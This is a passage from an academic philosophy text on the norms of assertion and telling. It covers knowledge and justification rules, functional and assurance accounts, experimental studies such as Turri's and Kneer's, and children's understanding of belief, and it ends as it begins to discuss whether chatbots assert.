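Much of the evidence for the knowledge rule comes from the way people ask and answer questions. Turri points out that "Do you know what time it is?" gets the same response as "What time is it?" People who can't answer may say "Sorry, I don't know", even if they were asked only about the time. If the knowledge rule is correct, they are explaining that they aren't entitled to answer. The rule would also explain why hearers may ask "How do you know?", why it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining", and why it seems wrong to tell people that their lottery tickets have lost based only on the odds, however long.

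None of this is decisive. Graham (2023) observes in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* that someone who asks "How do you know?" and hears excellent reasons doesn't then ask how the speaker *knows*. This suggests that the question was a request for reasons. Hearers also ask "Are you sure?", and if "How do you know?" showed that assertion requires knowledge, this question would show that it requires certainty. And perhaps people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it even though no rule requires them to know it.

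Jennifer Lackey has a counterexample to the knowledge rule that also counts against the belief rule. Stella is a teacher and a convinced creationist, but she recognises that the scientific evidence favours evolution. She tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, yet it seems the right thing for her to say. Lackey's version of the justification rule allows Stella's assertion, because the rule requires only that the claim be reasonable to believe.

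Each of these rules relates the speaker to *p* and doesn't mention the hearer. The clerk can follow any of them without finding out anything about the traveller. The exam candidate who knows when Waterloo was fought follows all four, although her examiner learns nothing about the battle. The stonewalling suspect who knows that he wasn't at home breaks all four with his tenth denial, but the denial is still an assertion.

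A follower of Grice might reply that the rule doesn't explain why it applies to an utterance. A parrot that squawks "It is cancelled" breaks no rule, so something about speakers, perhaps their intentions, must make the rule apply to their words. Even if so, the intention can't be to convince the hearer, because the rule applies to the candidate, who isn't trying to convince anyone. If she had guessed the date, she would have broken the rule by asserting something she didn't know.

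### Rules that mention the hearer

One could think that Stella did well because of what her pupils got from her. A few philosophers who sympathise with Williamson have included the audience in the rule for assertion. García-Carpintero's rule, that an assertion must put its audience in a position to know, is meant to bring out the social function of language. Hinchman and Pelling proposed similar rules in 2013. Christopher Willard-Kyle objects to García-Carpintero's rule and has argued instead for a norm on which the speaker must be in a position to know.

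Putting the audience into the rule creates difficulties in two cases. The exam candidate's examiner was already in a position to know the date, so her answer doesn't put him in one, and the rule, taken literally, forbids her correct answer. In the second case, suppose Joan of Arc knows that God speaks to her, but her accusers have been given such strong evidence of fraud that it would be unreasonable for them to take her word for it. Her statement doesn't put them in a position to know, so she breaks the rule by telling them the truth, though it would be odd to blame her for that.

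Tebben (2021), in *Assertions and Their Function*, derives a rule about the hearer from the purpose of assertion, which he takes to be roughly to get information from people who have it to people who need it. On his view, a speaker may assert something to a hearer if and only if

(i) doing so would improve the hearer's epistemic position with regard to it;

(ii) the speaker's justification for it is of an appropriate kind and strength.

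Condition (i) handles Stella's case well, since her pupils end up better placed than they were. But it seems to make the candidate's answer impermissible, unless we count what the examiner learns about the candidate, which isn't what she asserted.

Even if these rules could be repaired, they wouldn't require the speaker to aim at belief. They would give the clerk a reason to turn the monitor round for a doubtful traveller, because that would improve the traveller's evidence. But they wouldn't give him a reason to use a soothing voice, which might make the traveller more likely to believe him without putting the traveller in a better position to know.

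### What assertion is for

Other philosophers begin with the purpose of assertion and treat any rules as a means to it. Graham (2019), in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, argues that people go on making assertions because hearers benefit from true information and speakers benefit from influencing what hearers believe. Speakers can keep this influence only by providing true information often enough, since hearers who stopped benefiting would stop believing what they were told. Graham concludes that the function of assertion is to produce true beliefs in hearers.

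Travellers ask at the information point because the answers save them from waiting for trains that aren't coming. If the answers were wrong most of the time, travellers would stop asking, and the railway would have little reason to keep the information point. This doesn't depend on what any clerk intends.

Interests sometimes conflict, as when the clerk's cousin drives the taxi outside. Graham thinks something must then keep speakers honest, and that in humans it is largely social norms, since people tell the truth partly because others expect it and penalise those who don't. Green instead compares assertions to what biologists call handicaps, signals that are reliable because producing them puts the signaller at a disadvantage. Bruner, in *Assertions*, replies to Graham that both mechanisms may be at work, and that the threat of punishment will often fail to make an assertion strong evidence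 of what the speaker believes.

In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili describe studies of similar arrangements in animals. Ground squirrels, marmots, magpies and vervet monkeys all disregard individuals that often send unreliable signals. They warn against inferring from this what rules humans follow, but the studies suggest how a signal could be kept useful to its receivers without any Gricean intentions. A squirrel's alarm call can have the function of alerting other squirrels even if no squirrel has ever intended another to recognise its intention.

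Ruth Millikan has long sought to replace Grice's account with one based on functions. *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* (Millikan 2021) rejects the whole Gricean theory of communication, which Strawson had brought into the study of speech acts. On her view, a form of words survives because both speakers and hearers get something from it. Speakers keep using the indicative mood, and hearers keep responding to it, because it gives hearers true beliefs often enough. Speakers usually want hearers to have true beliefs, but the function doesn't depend on their wanting this.

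Kelp holds that the function of assertion is to generate knowledge, which takes more than producing a true belief. A clerk who correctly guesses that a train is cancelled may give a traveller a true belief, but not knowledge. Kelp argues that an assertion is good, as far as knowledge is concerned, if and only if it is disposed to generate knowledge in hearers. An assertion can have this disposition without generating knowledge every time, just as a vase can be fragile without breaking. So a well-informed answer can be a good assertion even if a stubborn traveller doesn't believe it.

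Kelp also explains why a practice that exists for the sake of hearers might have a rule that refers only to speakers. If speakers assert only what they know, hearers who believe them will usually gain knowledge. A speed limit likewise refers only to the speed of the car, though it exists partly to protect pedestrians. In *FFAA*, a chapter of their book on assertion, Kelp and Simion (2021) argue that this approach explains good assertion better than one that starts from a rule. Greco (2023) points out in *Sharing Knowledge*, a review of the book, that they treat which assertions are good and which are permissible as separate questions.

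The function of assertion is supposed to explain why people still make assertions, whereas an intention explains what a particular speaker does, including whether he tries again when a hearer doubts him.

The exam candidate's answer can belong to a practice whose function is to produce beliefs even though she doesn't intend to produce one. The examiner can find out what she knows because she answers with a sentence that she could use to inform somebody who didn't know the date. Similarly, when an engineer presses the test button on a smoke alarm, there is no fire and the engineer isn't trying to warn anybody, but the noise is still a warning signal, and the test would be useless if it weren't.

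A functional account therefore makes it true, in one sense, that assertion aims at the hearer's belief, but it doesn't save the argument about answering systems. If we replace premise (3) with the claim that telling people things has the function of making them believe those things, premise (4) would have to be that anyone who performs an act with a certain function has the goal of fulfilling that function. That isn't true of the exam candidate, whose goal is to pass. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn use the idea of function to ask whether AI systems can assert. Even if the information point's answers had the same function as the clerk's, it wouldn't follow that the system was trying to convince anyone.

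The function of assertion may also require more than the hearer's belief. A clerk who only wants the traveller to believe that the train is cancelled gets what he wants even if the train is running. On Graham's account, a false belief doesn't fulfil the function of assertion. On Kelp's account, a true belief based on an invented signal failure doesn't fulfil it either, at least if such a belief isn't knowledge.

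But the feedback Graham describes works only if hearers can tell, often enough, whether they are being told the truth. Travellers who are told that the 9:15 is cancelled and leave to catch a bus may never learn whether it ran. They could go on trusting an information point that announced far too many cancellations, and it would survive because people believed it rather than because it was right.

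It is also hard to show that assertion persists because it produces belief. The traveller who took a taxi because the railway would have to pay for it relied on the clerk's word without believing it. Perhaps assertion persists because it helps people coordinate, and belief is only the usual means. Since most people who rely on an assertion also believe it, the history of the practice would look much the same on either hypothesis.

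### Raising the hearer's confidence

Pagin's own account gives the hearer's belief a part in assertion without using intentions, rules or functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he summarises it by saying that an assertion is an utterance that is "prima facie informative". An utterance is informative, in his sense, if it is made partly because it is true. This comes to something different for each side:

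(i) the speaker believes the sentence firmly enough and utters it partly for that reason;

(ii) the hearer by default responds by raising their credence in what the sentence expresses, to a level above 0.5.

Credence is degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1. Suppose the traveller arrives with a credence of 0.1 that the 9:15 is cancelled, and moves to 0.9 when the clerk says that it is. That is the typical response to an assertion. If the clerk had said only that there was some trouble on the line, the traveller might have moved to 0.4, becoming more confident that the train was cancelled but still thinking that it probably wasn't.

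The words "prima facie" allow for exceptions. Pagin thinks these patterns are associated with surface features of an utterance, such as a declarative sentence and a typical intonation. A liar uses the same sentence and tone without the belief, and a suspicious traveller hears them without becoming more confident. The examiner's credence that Waterloo was fought in 1815 was already close to 1, so it hardly rises. The candidate has still made an assertion, because her utterance has the features that people normally respond to by becoming more confident.

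If Pagin is right, the effect on hearers helps to make assertion what it is, although Austin's scheme counts that effect as perlocutionary. But Pagin is describing what hearers tend to do. The clerk must say what he believes, partly because he believes it, and he needs no view about the traveller's credence. Dividing the account between speaker and hearer is controversial, but neither half requires an intention to convince, which is what matters for premise (3).

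### Experiments on what people should say

Philosophers who argue about the norm of assertion have mostly relied on their own judgements about examples, but Turri asked other people for theirs. In his story, Maria owns too many watches to remember them all, so she keeps an extremely accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks the inventory, which lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others that this was one of the rare cases where it was wrong.

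Turri asked 66 people online whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch, and excluded five who failed a comprehension question. Maria had the same evidence in both versions of the story, but she had the watch in only one. About 80% of those who read the false version said she shouldn't tell her guest that she has it, compared with only 3% of those who read the true version. In a further experiment, 105 people read a false version in which a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor asked the question. Between 65% and 74% said that Maria shouldn't say she had the watch, and raising the stakes made no significant difference. Turri concluded that the norm of assertion requires truth.

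Kneer's *The norm of assertion* (2018) reports different results from a story set at a station. Joe telephones June to ask the time, and she reads 5.30 from the platform clock. In one version, the clock stopped weeks ago and the time is really 4.18. Of the participants who read this version, 65% thought June should say it was 5.30, and 85% thought it was appropriate or permitted for her to say so. Almost none thought that 5.30 was the true time. In another version, the clock has stopped but happens to be right. Over 90% thought June could or should give the time, though only about a third thought she knew it. These results are evidence against both the truth rule and the knowledge rule.

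Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, suspected that the trouble lay in the word "should". It can ask what the rules require, but it can also ask what would serve a person's aims, as when we say that someone should take the earlier train. They repeated Turri's experiment and then asked people to explain their answers. Graham reports that 180 of 202 participants (89%) said that Maria shouldn't tell her guest she has the watch. Half of these 180 could pick any number of three reasons:

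- 91% chose that she would otherwise fail in her intention to tell the truth;
- 10% chose that she would violate the norms of conversation;
- 2% chose that her guest would face bad consequences.

The other half had to choose between two explanations. In this group, 64% said Maria would fail in her intention without breaking a rule, and 35% said she would both fail in her intention and break a rule.

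Marsili and Wiegmann then put the story in the past tense, so that Maria had already answered and it was too late to advise her. In this version, 155 of 200 participants (77.5%) gave answers approving of her false statement. The table shows how people judged false claims for which the speaker had good evidence. Its participant numbers are for whole experiments, some of which included people who read other versions of the story.

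| Experiment | Participants | Question | Approved of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri, watch | 61 | Should she say it? | About 20% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann, watch | 202 | Should she say it? | 11% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann, watch | 200 | Should she have said it? | 77.5% |
| Kneer, station clock | 337 | Should she say it? | 65% |
| Kneer, station clock | 337 | Is it appropriate or permitted? | 85% |
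| Kneer, friend's car | 350 | Should he say it? | 65% |
| Kneer, friend's car | 350 | Is it appropriate? | 90% |

Defenders of the truth and knowledge rules can reply that people were only excusing the speaker. Turri had found that people do this in other cases. When a driver breaks the speed limit because her speedometer is faulty, about half of participants deny that she is doing anything incorrect, but over 90% agree that she broke a rule if they can add that she did so inadvertently. Marsili and Wiegmann offered a similar choice to the 155 people who approved of Maria's statement, and 139 of them said that she hadn't broken the rules of conversation at all.

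Replying to Kneer in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri (2021) reports that the 2018 studies contained a confound and that removing it restored the result in favour of truth. But in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, Kneer (2021) again found that people approved of well-supported false claims, in two studies with 1,091 participants in total. In one study, a man has good reason to believe that his colleague drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. Between 75% and 83% of participants in each country thought he should say that she drives an American car. In the other study, a man at an airport tells a stranger which gate her flight leaves from. At least 96% in each country approved if he had read it on the departure list, and at most 12% approved if he only had a hunch.

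These results favour the justification rule, but they don't fully explain the disagreement. Many of Kneer's participants approved of false claims even when the question used "should" in the present tense, so something about the watch story probably matters as well as the wording.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the belief aim. They vary whether the claim is true, how good the speaker's evidence is and how the question is worded, but not whether the hearer will believe the answer or whether the speaker wants to be believed. In the main stories, somebody asks a sincere question and would presumably accept the reply. Participants also judged whether the speaker should say something, not what makes it an assertion when she does.

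Graham nevertheless thinks Turri's participants said that Maria shouldn't claim to own the watch because they take the point of asserting to be conveying knowledge, and she would fail to convey any. Some of Turri's other evidence supports this, such as people's use of "Just so you know" to introduce information. But 91% of participants chose the explanation that Maria would fail in her intention *to tell the truth*. She could fulfil that intention even if the guest didn't believe her. None of the three options mentioned what the guest would believe, so participants who thought that mattered had no direct way to say so.

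A better test would keep Maria's evidence and the truth of her answer fixed and change the guest. In one version, the guest wants to know whether Maria has the watch. In another, he has already seen it in her cabinet, and in a third, he is certain that she is lying whatever she says. Participants could judge whether Maria asserted that she owns it, whether she told the guest so, and whether her answer succeeded. If they thought that she asserted it in all three versions but succeeded only in the first, that would suggest that people treat belief as a standard of success for assertion without requiring the speaker to aim at it.

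## Telling compared with asserting, and the invitation to trust

Someone who wants to keep the argument about answering systems can concede that people often assert things without trying to convince anybody. The argument is about answers, and every answer has somebody who asked for it. Premises (2) and (3) relied on speaker meaning, which diarists and mathematics teachers have too. A single claim about telling can replace them both:

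(2*) To tell someone that *p*, one must intend them to believe that *p*.

Together with premises (1) and (4), this still implies that every answering system aims at its asker's beliefs. It is also easier to defend than premise (3), because tellers aim to inform their hearers, and people who want to inform a traveller presumably want the traveller to believe them.

In *Problems of Sincerity* (2005), Richard Moran sorts assertions in a way that seems to support (2*). Some, such as exam answers and speeches in a formal debate, aren't meant to inform anyone. Others are meant to convince by reminding hearers of something or leading them through a proof, so it doesn't matter whether the speaker believes what he says. Moran counts only the remaining cases as telling, those in which the speaker asks the hearer to believe *him*.

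### An addressee, uptake and an intention to inform

Suppose Bill says that the station is closed, intending to inform Lisa, but she has already left the room. He hasn't told her, because telling requires uptake as well as an addressee and an intention to inform. If Lisa had heard and understood him from the doorway, he would have told her that the station was closed, even if she thought he was joking about his sources. Telling doesn't require belief, as the ordinary report "He told her, but she didn't believe him" shows.

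According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, recent work on silencing includes the view that speakers fail to assert anything if their hearers understand them but refuse to take them seriously. This requirement seems too strong for telling. If a traveller hears a clerk say that the 9:15 train is cancelled, but laughs and goes to the platform anyway, the clerk has still told him.

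The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker uses "tellings" for assertions that aim to let the hearer know what the speaker already knows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her account, in telling someone that *p* a speaker

(i) comes under the rule that one must know what one asserts;

(ii) undertakes responsibility to the hearer for the truth of *p*;

(iii) represents herself as knowing that *p*.

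Fricker thinks that only explicit utterances meet these conditions. A clerk who says "I'd look at the buses if I were you" may convey that the train was cancelled, but he can deny having said so. Her critics reply that explicit utterances also leave some of the meaning for the hearer to work out. A traveller who has asked about two trains may have to guess which one "It is cancelled" refers to. García-Carpintero adds that people shamelessly deny things they said outright, and that denying a hint can be just as improper. He concludes that by Fricker's standards "almost nothing is an assertion".

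None of the three conditions mentions the hearer's belief, which comes in only through the purpose of letting the hearer know. That purpose is ambiguous. In one sense, the clerk fails if the traveller doesn't believe him, because the traveller then doesn't come to know that the train is cancelled. In another sense, the clerk has let the traveller know once he has made the information available, and he could say, "I let him know, and he took no notice."

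### Believing the speaker

G. E. M. Anscombe wrote in 1979 that it is an insult not to be believed. Austin had made a similar remark in 1946 about refusing to accept a speaker's "I know". Hazlett (2017), who quotes them both, asks why refusing someone's word should be insulting. The insult would be puzzling if a speaker's word were only evidence, like a footprint, since declining to draw a conclusion from a footprint insults no one.

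The assurance view tries to explain this. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Moran argues that a speaker who tells people something gives them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. As Kathryn Petroff explains in *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, he uses a contrast like Grice's between a photograph and a drawing, in which viewers have to rely on the person who made the drawing but not on the photographer.

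Moran objects that Grice doesn't explain why recognising a speaker's intention should give anyone a reason for belief. A detective who finds a cigarette end in an ashtray will normally trust it less once he learns that somebody left it there to make him believe something. Speakers also produce their words on purpose, often to influence what people believe, so if those words were merely evidence, hearers should treat them like doctored evidence. Moran answers that a teller openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, so the hearer can believe *her*, and can complain to her if she was wrong.

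Moran compares telling to apologizing. Even if a man's face shows beyond doubt that he is sorry, the person he has hurt may still want him to say so. Saying it wouldn't teach her anything new about his feelings, but he would be acknowledging them to her. Similarly, a traveller who could read the clerk's mind would learn that the clerk believes the train is cancelled, but the clerk wouldn't have given his word on it.

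Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes the teller as issuing an invitation. In his example, a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him that it is noon. If he doesn't think this gives him any reason to believe that it is noon, he slights her. A bystander who overhears her and has the same reaction doesn't slight her, because she didn't invite him to trust her. Nor does the man slight her if he doubts only her watch, having seen her bang it against a lamp-post. On Hinchman's analysis, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer that *p* if and only if the hearer recognises that the speaker, in asserting that *p*, intends

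(i) the hearer to gain access to a prima facie entitlement to believe that *p*;

(ii) the hearer to recognise intention (i);

(iii) the hearer to gain access to this entitlement as a direct result of recognising intention (i).

A prima facie entitlement is a right to believe something unless there is a good enough reason not to. Hinchman's analysis has the same structure as Grice's, except that the speaker intends the hearer to have an entitlement to a belief rather than the belief itself. It also requires uptake, meaning that the hearer must actually recognise the intention.

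Another of Hinchman's examples shows that a person can try to produce a belief while deliberately avoiding telling. Stephen thinks that Anna was cruel to her mother and wants to convince her of this, but he knows that telling her would start a row. So he muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of the remarks did seem a bit cruel. If this works, Anna will believe what he wanted her to, but she won't be entitled to demand that he justify it, because he never offered her his word.

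### Whether a speaker's word is evidence

Graham replies to Moran in a review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He points out that people are suspicious of the cigarette end because they imagine that somebody planted it to mislead. If somebody had left it there to help the detective, it might be good evidence. A theist may believe that God arranged the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could discover them, without thinking that God is a fraud.

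Graham also asks why a hearer should be moved by an assurance. He answers on Moran's behalf that people rarely risk blame for a claim without good grounds, which is much like Shapiro's point about commitments. This makes an assurance a special kind of evidence and explains why people other than the hearer can use it. Similarly, only the police may enforce a speed limit, but every driver who knows about the penalties has a reason to expect others to keep to it.

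Jennifer Lackey also criticises the assurance view, and overhearers are a difficulty for some versions of it. Suppose a second traveller, next in the queue, hears the clerk say that the 9:15 is cancelled. She seems to have as good a reason to go to the bus stop as the traveller who asked. Moran accepts this and reserves only the right to complain for the addressee. Hinchman holds that the overhearer has to reason from evidence that the clerk is trustworthy, treating him as a "truth-gauge", whereas the traveller who asked can simply trust him. Moran's position seems more plausible, since it explains why only the traveller who asked has a grievance against the clerk without implying that the overhearer was less reasonable to believe him.

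Hearers may also need evidence earlier than Moran allows. He thinks that a speaker's reliability matters only once the hearer has understood which speech act the speaker is performing. Petroff objects that hearers often use evidence to identify the speech act. If Mary comes in from a blizzard covered in snow and says that it is a beautiful day, Bill looks at the snow and concludes that she is joking.

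This dispute is about why hearers should believe what people tell them. A defender of (2*) gains little from either answer, because the clerk can offer his word to the traveller, whether as evidence or as an assurance, without trying to make the traveller accept it. Even Graham, who takes the Gricean side, allows that the intention to produce belief may not be part of telling. He also doubts that all telling is assuring, because young children tell us where their toys are but rarely if ever take on the responsibilities that Moran describes.

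### Inviting belief without aiming at it

Hinchman separates three things that a speaker typically intends:

(a) that an entitlement to believe *p* become available to the hearer;

(b) that the hearer acquire the entitlement by trusting the speaker;

(c) that the hearer actually believe *p*.

Only intention (a) belongs to the illocutionary act of telling, and the hearer fulfils it just by recognising it. Intention (c) concerns a perlocutionary effect. A hearer can also trust a speaker without believing what she tells him. For example, a man may trust a friend to report the weather accurately but know that the "window" she is looking through is a realistic painting. When she tells him that it is sunny, he trusts her but doesn't believe it.

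If Hinchman is right, (2*) is false. He thinks it can make sense to issue an invitation that is certain to be refused, as when someone says, "You're a fool, take my word for it." Grice thought that people can't intend what they see no chance of achieving, so his account rules such cases out, which Hinchman calls a fatal flaw.

Hinchman comes close to the same difficulty, because he says that sincere tellers intend (b) as well as (a). On Grice's principle, a speaker who is certain that the hearer won't trust her can't intend (b). But Hinchman's formal analysis mentions only (a), so he can treat (b) as something tellers usually intend.

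Someone can issue an invitation without trying to get it accepted, though a defender of (2*) might deny this. People invite difficult relatives to weddings out of duty and would be just as happy if the relatives stayed at home. These are real invitations, because a relative who accepts is entitled to attend. The host needs to be ready to honour the invitation. Similarly, a clerk who doesn't mind whether the traveller believes him can still invite the traveller to rely on his word, provided he will answer for it if the traveller does.

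Tanesini, in *The gift of testimony*, thinks that telling is closer to offering a gift than to making a promise. She points to the gratitude of people who receive testimony and the gratification of those who give it. Givers usually hope their gifts will be accepted, so this comparison fits better with the view that assertion aims at the hearer's belief. Still, the clerk may be pleased when a traveller believes him even if that pleasure wasn't his reason for answering.

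According to Mark Jary, an assertion, unlike an order, presents the hearer as free to reject it. A guard who says "Stand behind the yellow line" isn't offering passengers the choice of standing in front of it, but the clerk who says that the train is cancelled leaves the traveller free to doubt it. This fits the idea of an invitation, but it isn't enough to refute (2*), since a shopkeeper also leaves customers free to refuse and may still try very hard to sell them something. Jary's contrast counts against methods that prevent rejection, such as a tone of voice that travellers can't resist. The case against (2*) depends instead on tellers who, like the dutiful host, would be content with a refusal.

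### Whether every answer is a telling

Premise (1) assumes that people who answer questions thereby tell the questioner something. Moran's exam case is even further from informing than that of the candidate who gives the date of Waterloo. A teacher asks a student to describe the causes of the American Civil War. The student outlines the lectures' account, which plays down slavery, although he isn't convinced by it. He asserts things he doesn't believe, but he isn't trying to mislead the teacher about the war or about his own opinions. The teacher only wants to know whether he understood the lectures.

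The student poses the same dilemma for (2*) as the Waterloo candidate did for the original premises. Examiners do say "Tell me when the battle took place", using "tell" loosely to mean only "state". In that sense, (1) is true of human answerers but (2*) is false. If telling requires an intention to inform, (2*) is more plausible but (1) is false. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense of "tell".

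Someone can read out a measurement without vouching for its accuracy. Suppose a patient asks what the thermometer shows, and a nurse looks at it and says "38.2". She has told him what it shows, not what his temperature is, so what she told him is true even if the thermometer is faulty. The thermometer itself doesn't tell anybody anything in the strict sense. Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony*, takes from Edward Craig a distinction between a good informant and a mere source of information. By that distinction, the nurse is an informant about the reading, while the thermometer is a source of information about the patient. Fricker asks whether institutional bodies are ever more than sources. Her examples of what people learn from include committee publications and websites such as Wikipedia.

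An answerer can also cite somebody else. In Hinchman's example, a speaker says that the Liar Paradox is older than St Paul, adds "don't take my word for it", and names an ancient author the hearer can look up. Hinchman thinks the speaker has still asserted the claim but has withdrawn his telling of it. A clerk who says of a train, "The data feed lists it as cancelled, but I can't vouch for that", doesn't even assert that the train is cancelled.

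The nurse and the clerk are still telling people what the thermometer shows and what the feed lists. So a defender of premise (1) can say that these answers are tellings with more modest content. If (2*) were true, the clerk would have to aim only at a belief about the feed in order to tell the traveller what it lists.

But someone who answers by quoting a source may still be trying to make the asker believe it. The clerk might mention what the feed lists because he knows that travellers treat it as settled. He would then be trying, much as Stephen did with Anna, to produce a belief without giving his word for it. A system could likewise avoid telling its askers anything in the strict sense and still choose the quotations they were most likely to believe.

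## Whether children and language models can assert without thinking about beliefs

When a parent asks a two-year-old what she did today, she may answer, "Zoo!" The parent learns that she went to the zoo, and most people would say that she told the parent so. According to premise (3), she meant it only if she intended the parent to believe it by recognising that intention. It seems she couldn't intend this without some idea of what a belief is, and many psychologists doubt that two-year-olds have one. If she can tell people things without understanding belief, premise (3) is false.

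Williams and Bayne (2024) use this example in *Chatting with Bots* when they ask whether language models can assert anything. A model may not think about its users' beliefs either. But people are less willing to say that a model tells them things than that a child does, so the case of models also casts doubt on premise (1).

### How much thinking Grice's intention requires

Grice himself worried that a communicative intention might be "too sophisticated a state to be found in a language-destitute creature", a remark Richard Moore quotes in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*. That would be a problem for Grice's account. He wanted such intentions to explain language, so he couldn't assume that only people who already speak can have them.

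On Dan Sperber's account, a traveller who understands the clerk has to grasp that the clerk intends her to believe that he intends her to believe that the 9:15 is cancelled, which is four attitudes nested one inside another. Moore reports an experiment by Liddle and Nettle in which ten- and eleven-year-olds did slightly better than chance with three levels and no better than chance with four. In an earlier study, six-year-olds could reason about one person's belief about another's belief, but five-year-olds couldn't. Yet five-year-olds routinely tell people things. Even adults may rarely think this way, since Williams and Bayne cite evidence that people in conversation mostly rely on cruder shortcuts.

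The argument about answering systems depends only on the innermost level of Gricean intention, the intention that the hearer believe something. So the most important question about young children is whether they understand that other people have beliefs at all.

### What young children understand about belief

Psychologists usually use a short story to test whether children can think about other people's beliefs. A girl puts a toy in one of two boxes, and somebody moves it to the other box while she is away. The child has to say where the girl will look when she returns. According to *Actions do not speak louder than words*, children from about the age of four choose the first box, where the girl thinks the toy is, while younger ones choose the box it is really in. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies of such tasks, because some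 had reported success at three. Children typically fail until they are about three years and eight months old. The younger ones do worse than chance, so they are not just confused by the story.

Experiments that don't rely on speech seemed to show that children understand false beliefs much earlier. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a 2005 study by Onishi and Baillargeon, who took longer looking as a sign of surprise. The 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor searched for an object where it had moved in her absence than when she searched where she had left it. In 2007, Southgate and colleagues tracked two-year-olds' eyes during a film in which a woman saw a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. The puppet took the ball away while her back was turned, and most of the children then looked first towards the box where she should have expected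 to find it.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the 2007 result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed in both of their attempts. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, used the original films and included two of the original researchers on their team. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, looked for a simpler ability, distinguishing a person who knows something from one who doesn't.

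| Study | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues, 2007 | 36 tested and 20 analysed, about 25 months old | Most looked first to where the woman should have expected the ball |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, 2018 | 48 aged two to three, then 78 aged 25 months | Neither experiment repeated the result |
| Kampis and colleagues, 2021 | 160 tested and 49 analysed, 24 to 26 months old | 22 of 49 (45%) looked first to where she should have expected it, which is no better than chance |
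| Schuwerk and colleagues, 2025 | 521 aged 18 to 27 months | Their looks did not distinguish knowledge from ignorance as predicted |

In a practice round of the 2021 experiment, only 49 of 90 children (54%) looked to the right place in time, even though the woman saw where the ball went and so there was no false belief to consider. If a film doesn't get children to predict what a person will do, it can't show whether they use her beliefs to predict it. In the 2025 study, 703 adults did look differently depending on whether a person knew or didn't know something. The researchers left open whether the toddlers lacked this ability or only failed to show it.

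However, Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers took characters' false beliefs into account in deciding which ones they liked. When the characters hadn't seen a toy being moved, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be, apparently because that character was trying to help someone get the toy.

Such results may have simpler explanations. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* lists several, including that infants follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something". *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* discusses an experiment in which children could show what they expected by moving a mat to one of two boxes. More of them got both versions of the task right than got both wrong. But 24 of the 47 moved the mat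 to the box with the object in it in both versions, whether or not the person in the story knew it was there.

So it remains uncertain whether two-year-olds think about beliefs. To defend premise (3), one would have to show that they do and that they speak in order to change beliefs. Alternatively, one could argue that toddlers are only learning how to tell people things and don't yet do it.

That reply doesn't work for another group of speakers. Pagin and Glüer (2003), in *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers*, argue that some autistic people have ordinary linguistic abilities but a severely impaired capacity to understand what it is to have beliefs. Suppose such a man works at the information point. He checks the feed whenever someone asks about a train, and he tells a traveller that the 9:15 is cancelled. His performance on a false-belief test would be a strange reason to deny that he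 told her this. A defender could object that people fail such tests for many reasons, and that a severe impairment isn't a complete absence. But premise (3) is supposed to hold of every speaker, so a single clear case would refute it.

### Simpler intentions

Moore thinks that Grice's critics, and many of his defenders, overestimate what communication requires. Like Neale, he replaces Grice's clause about the hearer's reasons with one that rules out deception. He adds that a speaker can openly intend a response other than a belief, such as looking at something, attending to it or handing something over. Orang-utans and bonobos point to show an experimenter where to find a hidden tool needed to feed them. Low-ranking chimpanzees prefer food that a dominant one hasn't seen. An animal could do these things without understanding that beliefs can be false.

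Moore uses an imagined case to show how a speaker could want an intention recognised without having complicated thoughts. An early human has found a promising place to dig for tubers, but a companion some distance away has the digging tool. Pointing at the ground is useless if she isn't looking, and jumping up and down may attract her attention without showing her what he wants. So he catches her eye and then points. Catching her eye makes the pointing open, and the pointing gets her to look at the ground. Moore argues that he can do this with two simple intentions, that she attend to his gesture and that she look at the ground.

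A child who tugs her father's sleeve and says "Dog!" fits this account well, but the child who says "Zoo!" fits it less easily, because the zoo is miles away and her parent has nothing to look at. Most answers at the information point are also about things the hearer can't see. Moore allows that a speaker may draw attention to an event, so perhaps the child wants her parent to think about the visit. But a parent who knew nothing about the visit could hardly attend to it as something that happened without coming to believe that it happened.

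Moore answers that communication may work by producing beliefs even if the communicator doesn't think of them as beliefs. For example, a child who says "Cupboard!" may just want her father to get the biscuits, though he will go only if he believes they are there. If wanting him to get them counts as intending him to have that belief, a speaker can fail every false-belief test and still aim at belief. If it doesn't, Moore has kept the structure of Grice's intention but given up the intention that the hearer believe something, which the argument about answering systems depends on.

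### Four objections to chatbot assertion

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that language-model chatbots assert things. First, people keep using chatbots partly because their answers are informative often enough, so informing people may be one of a chatbot's functions. Second, chatbots seem to perform different speech acts, such as asking questions and giving warnings, and people object to a falsehood in an answer but not in a story they asked for. Third, chatbots do much of what commitment theorists expect of asserters, since they can defend a claim, explain it, and take it back when shown that it is wrong.

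They then set out four objections:

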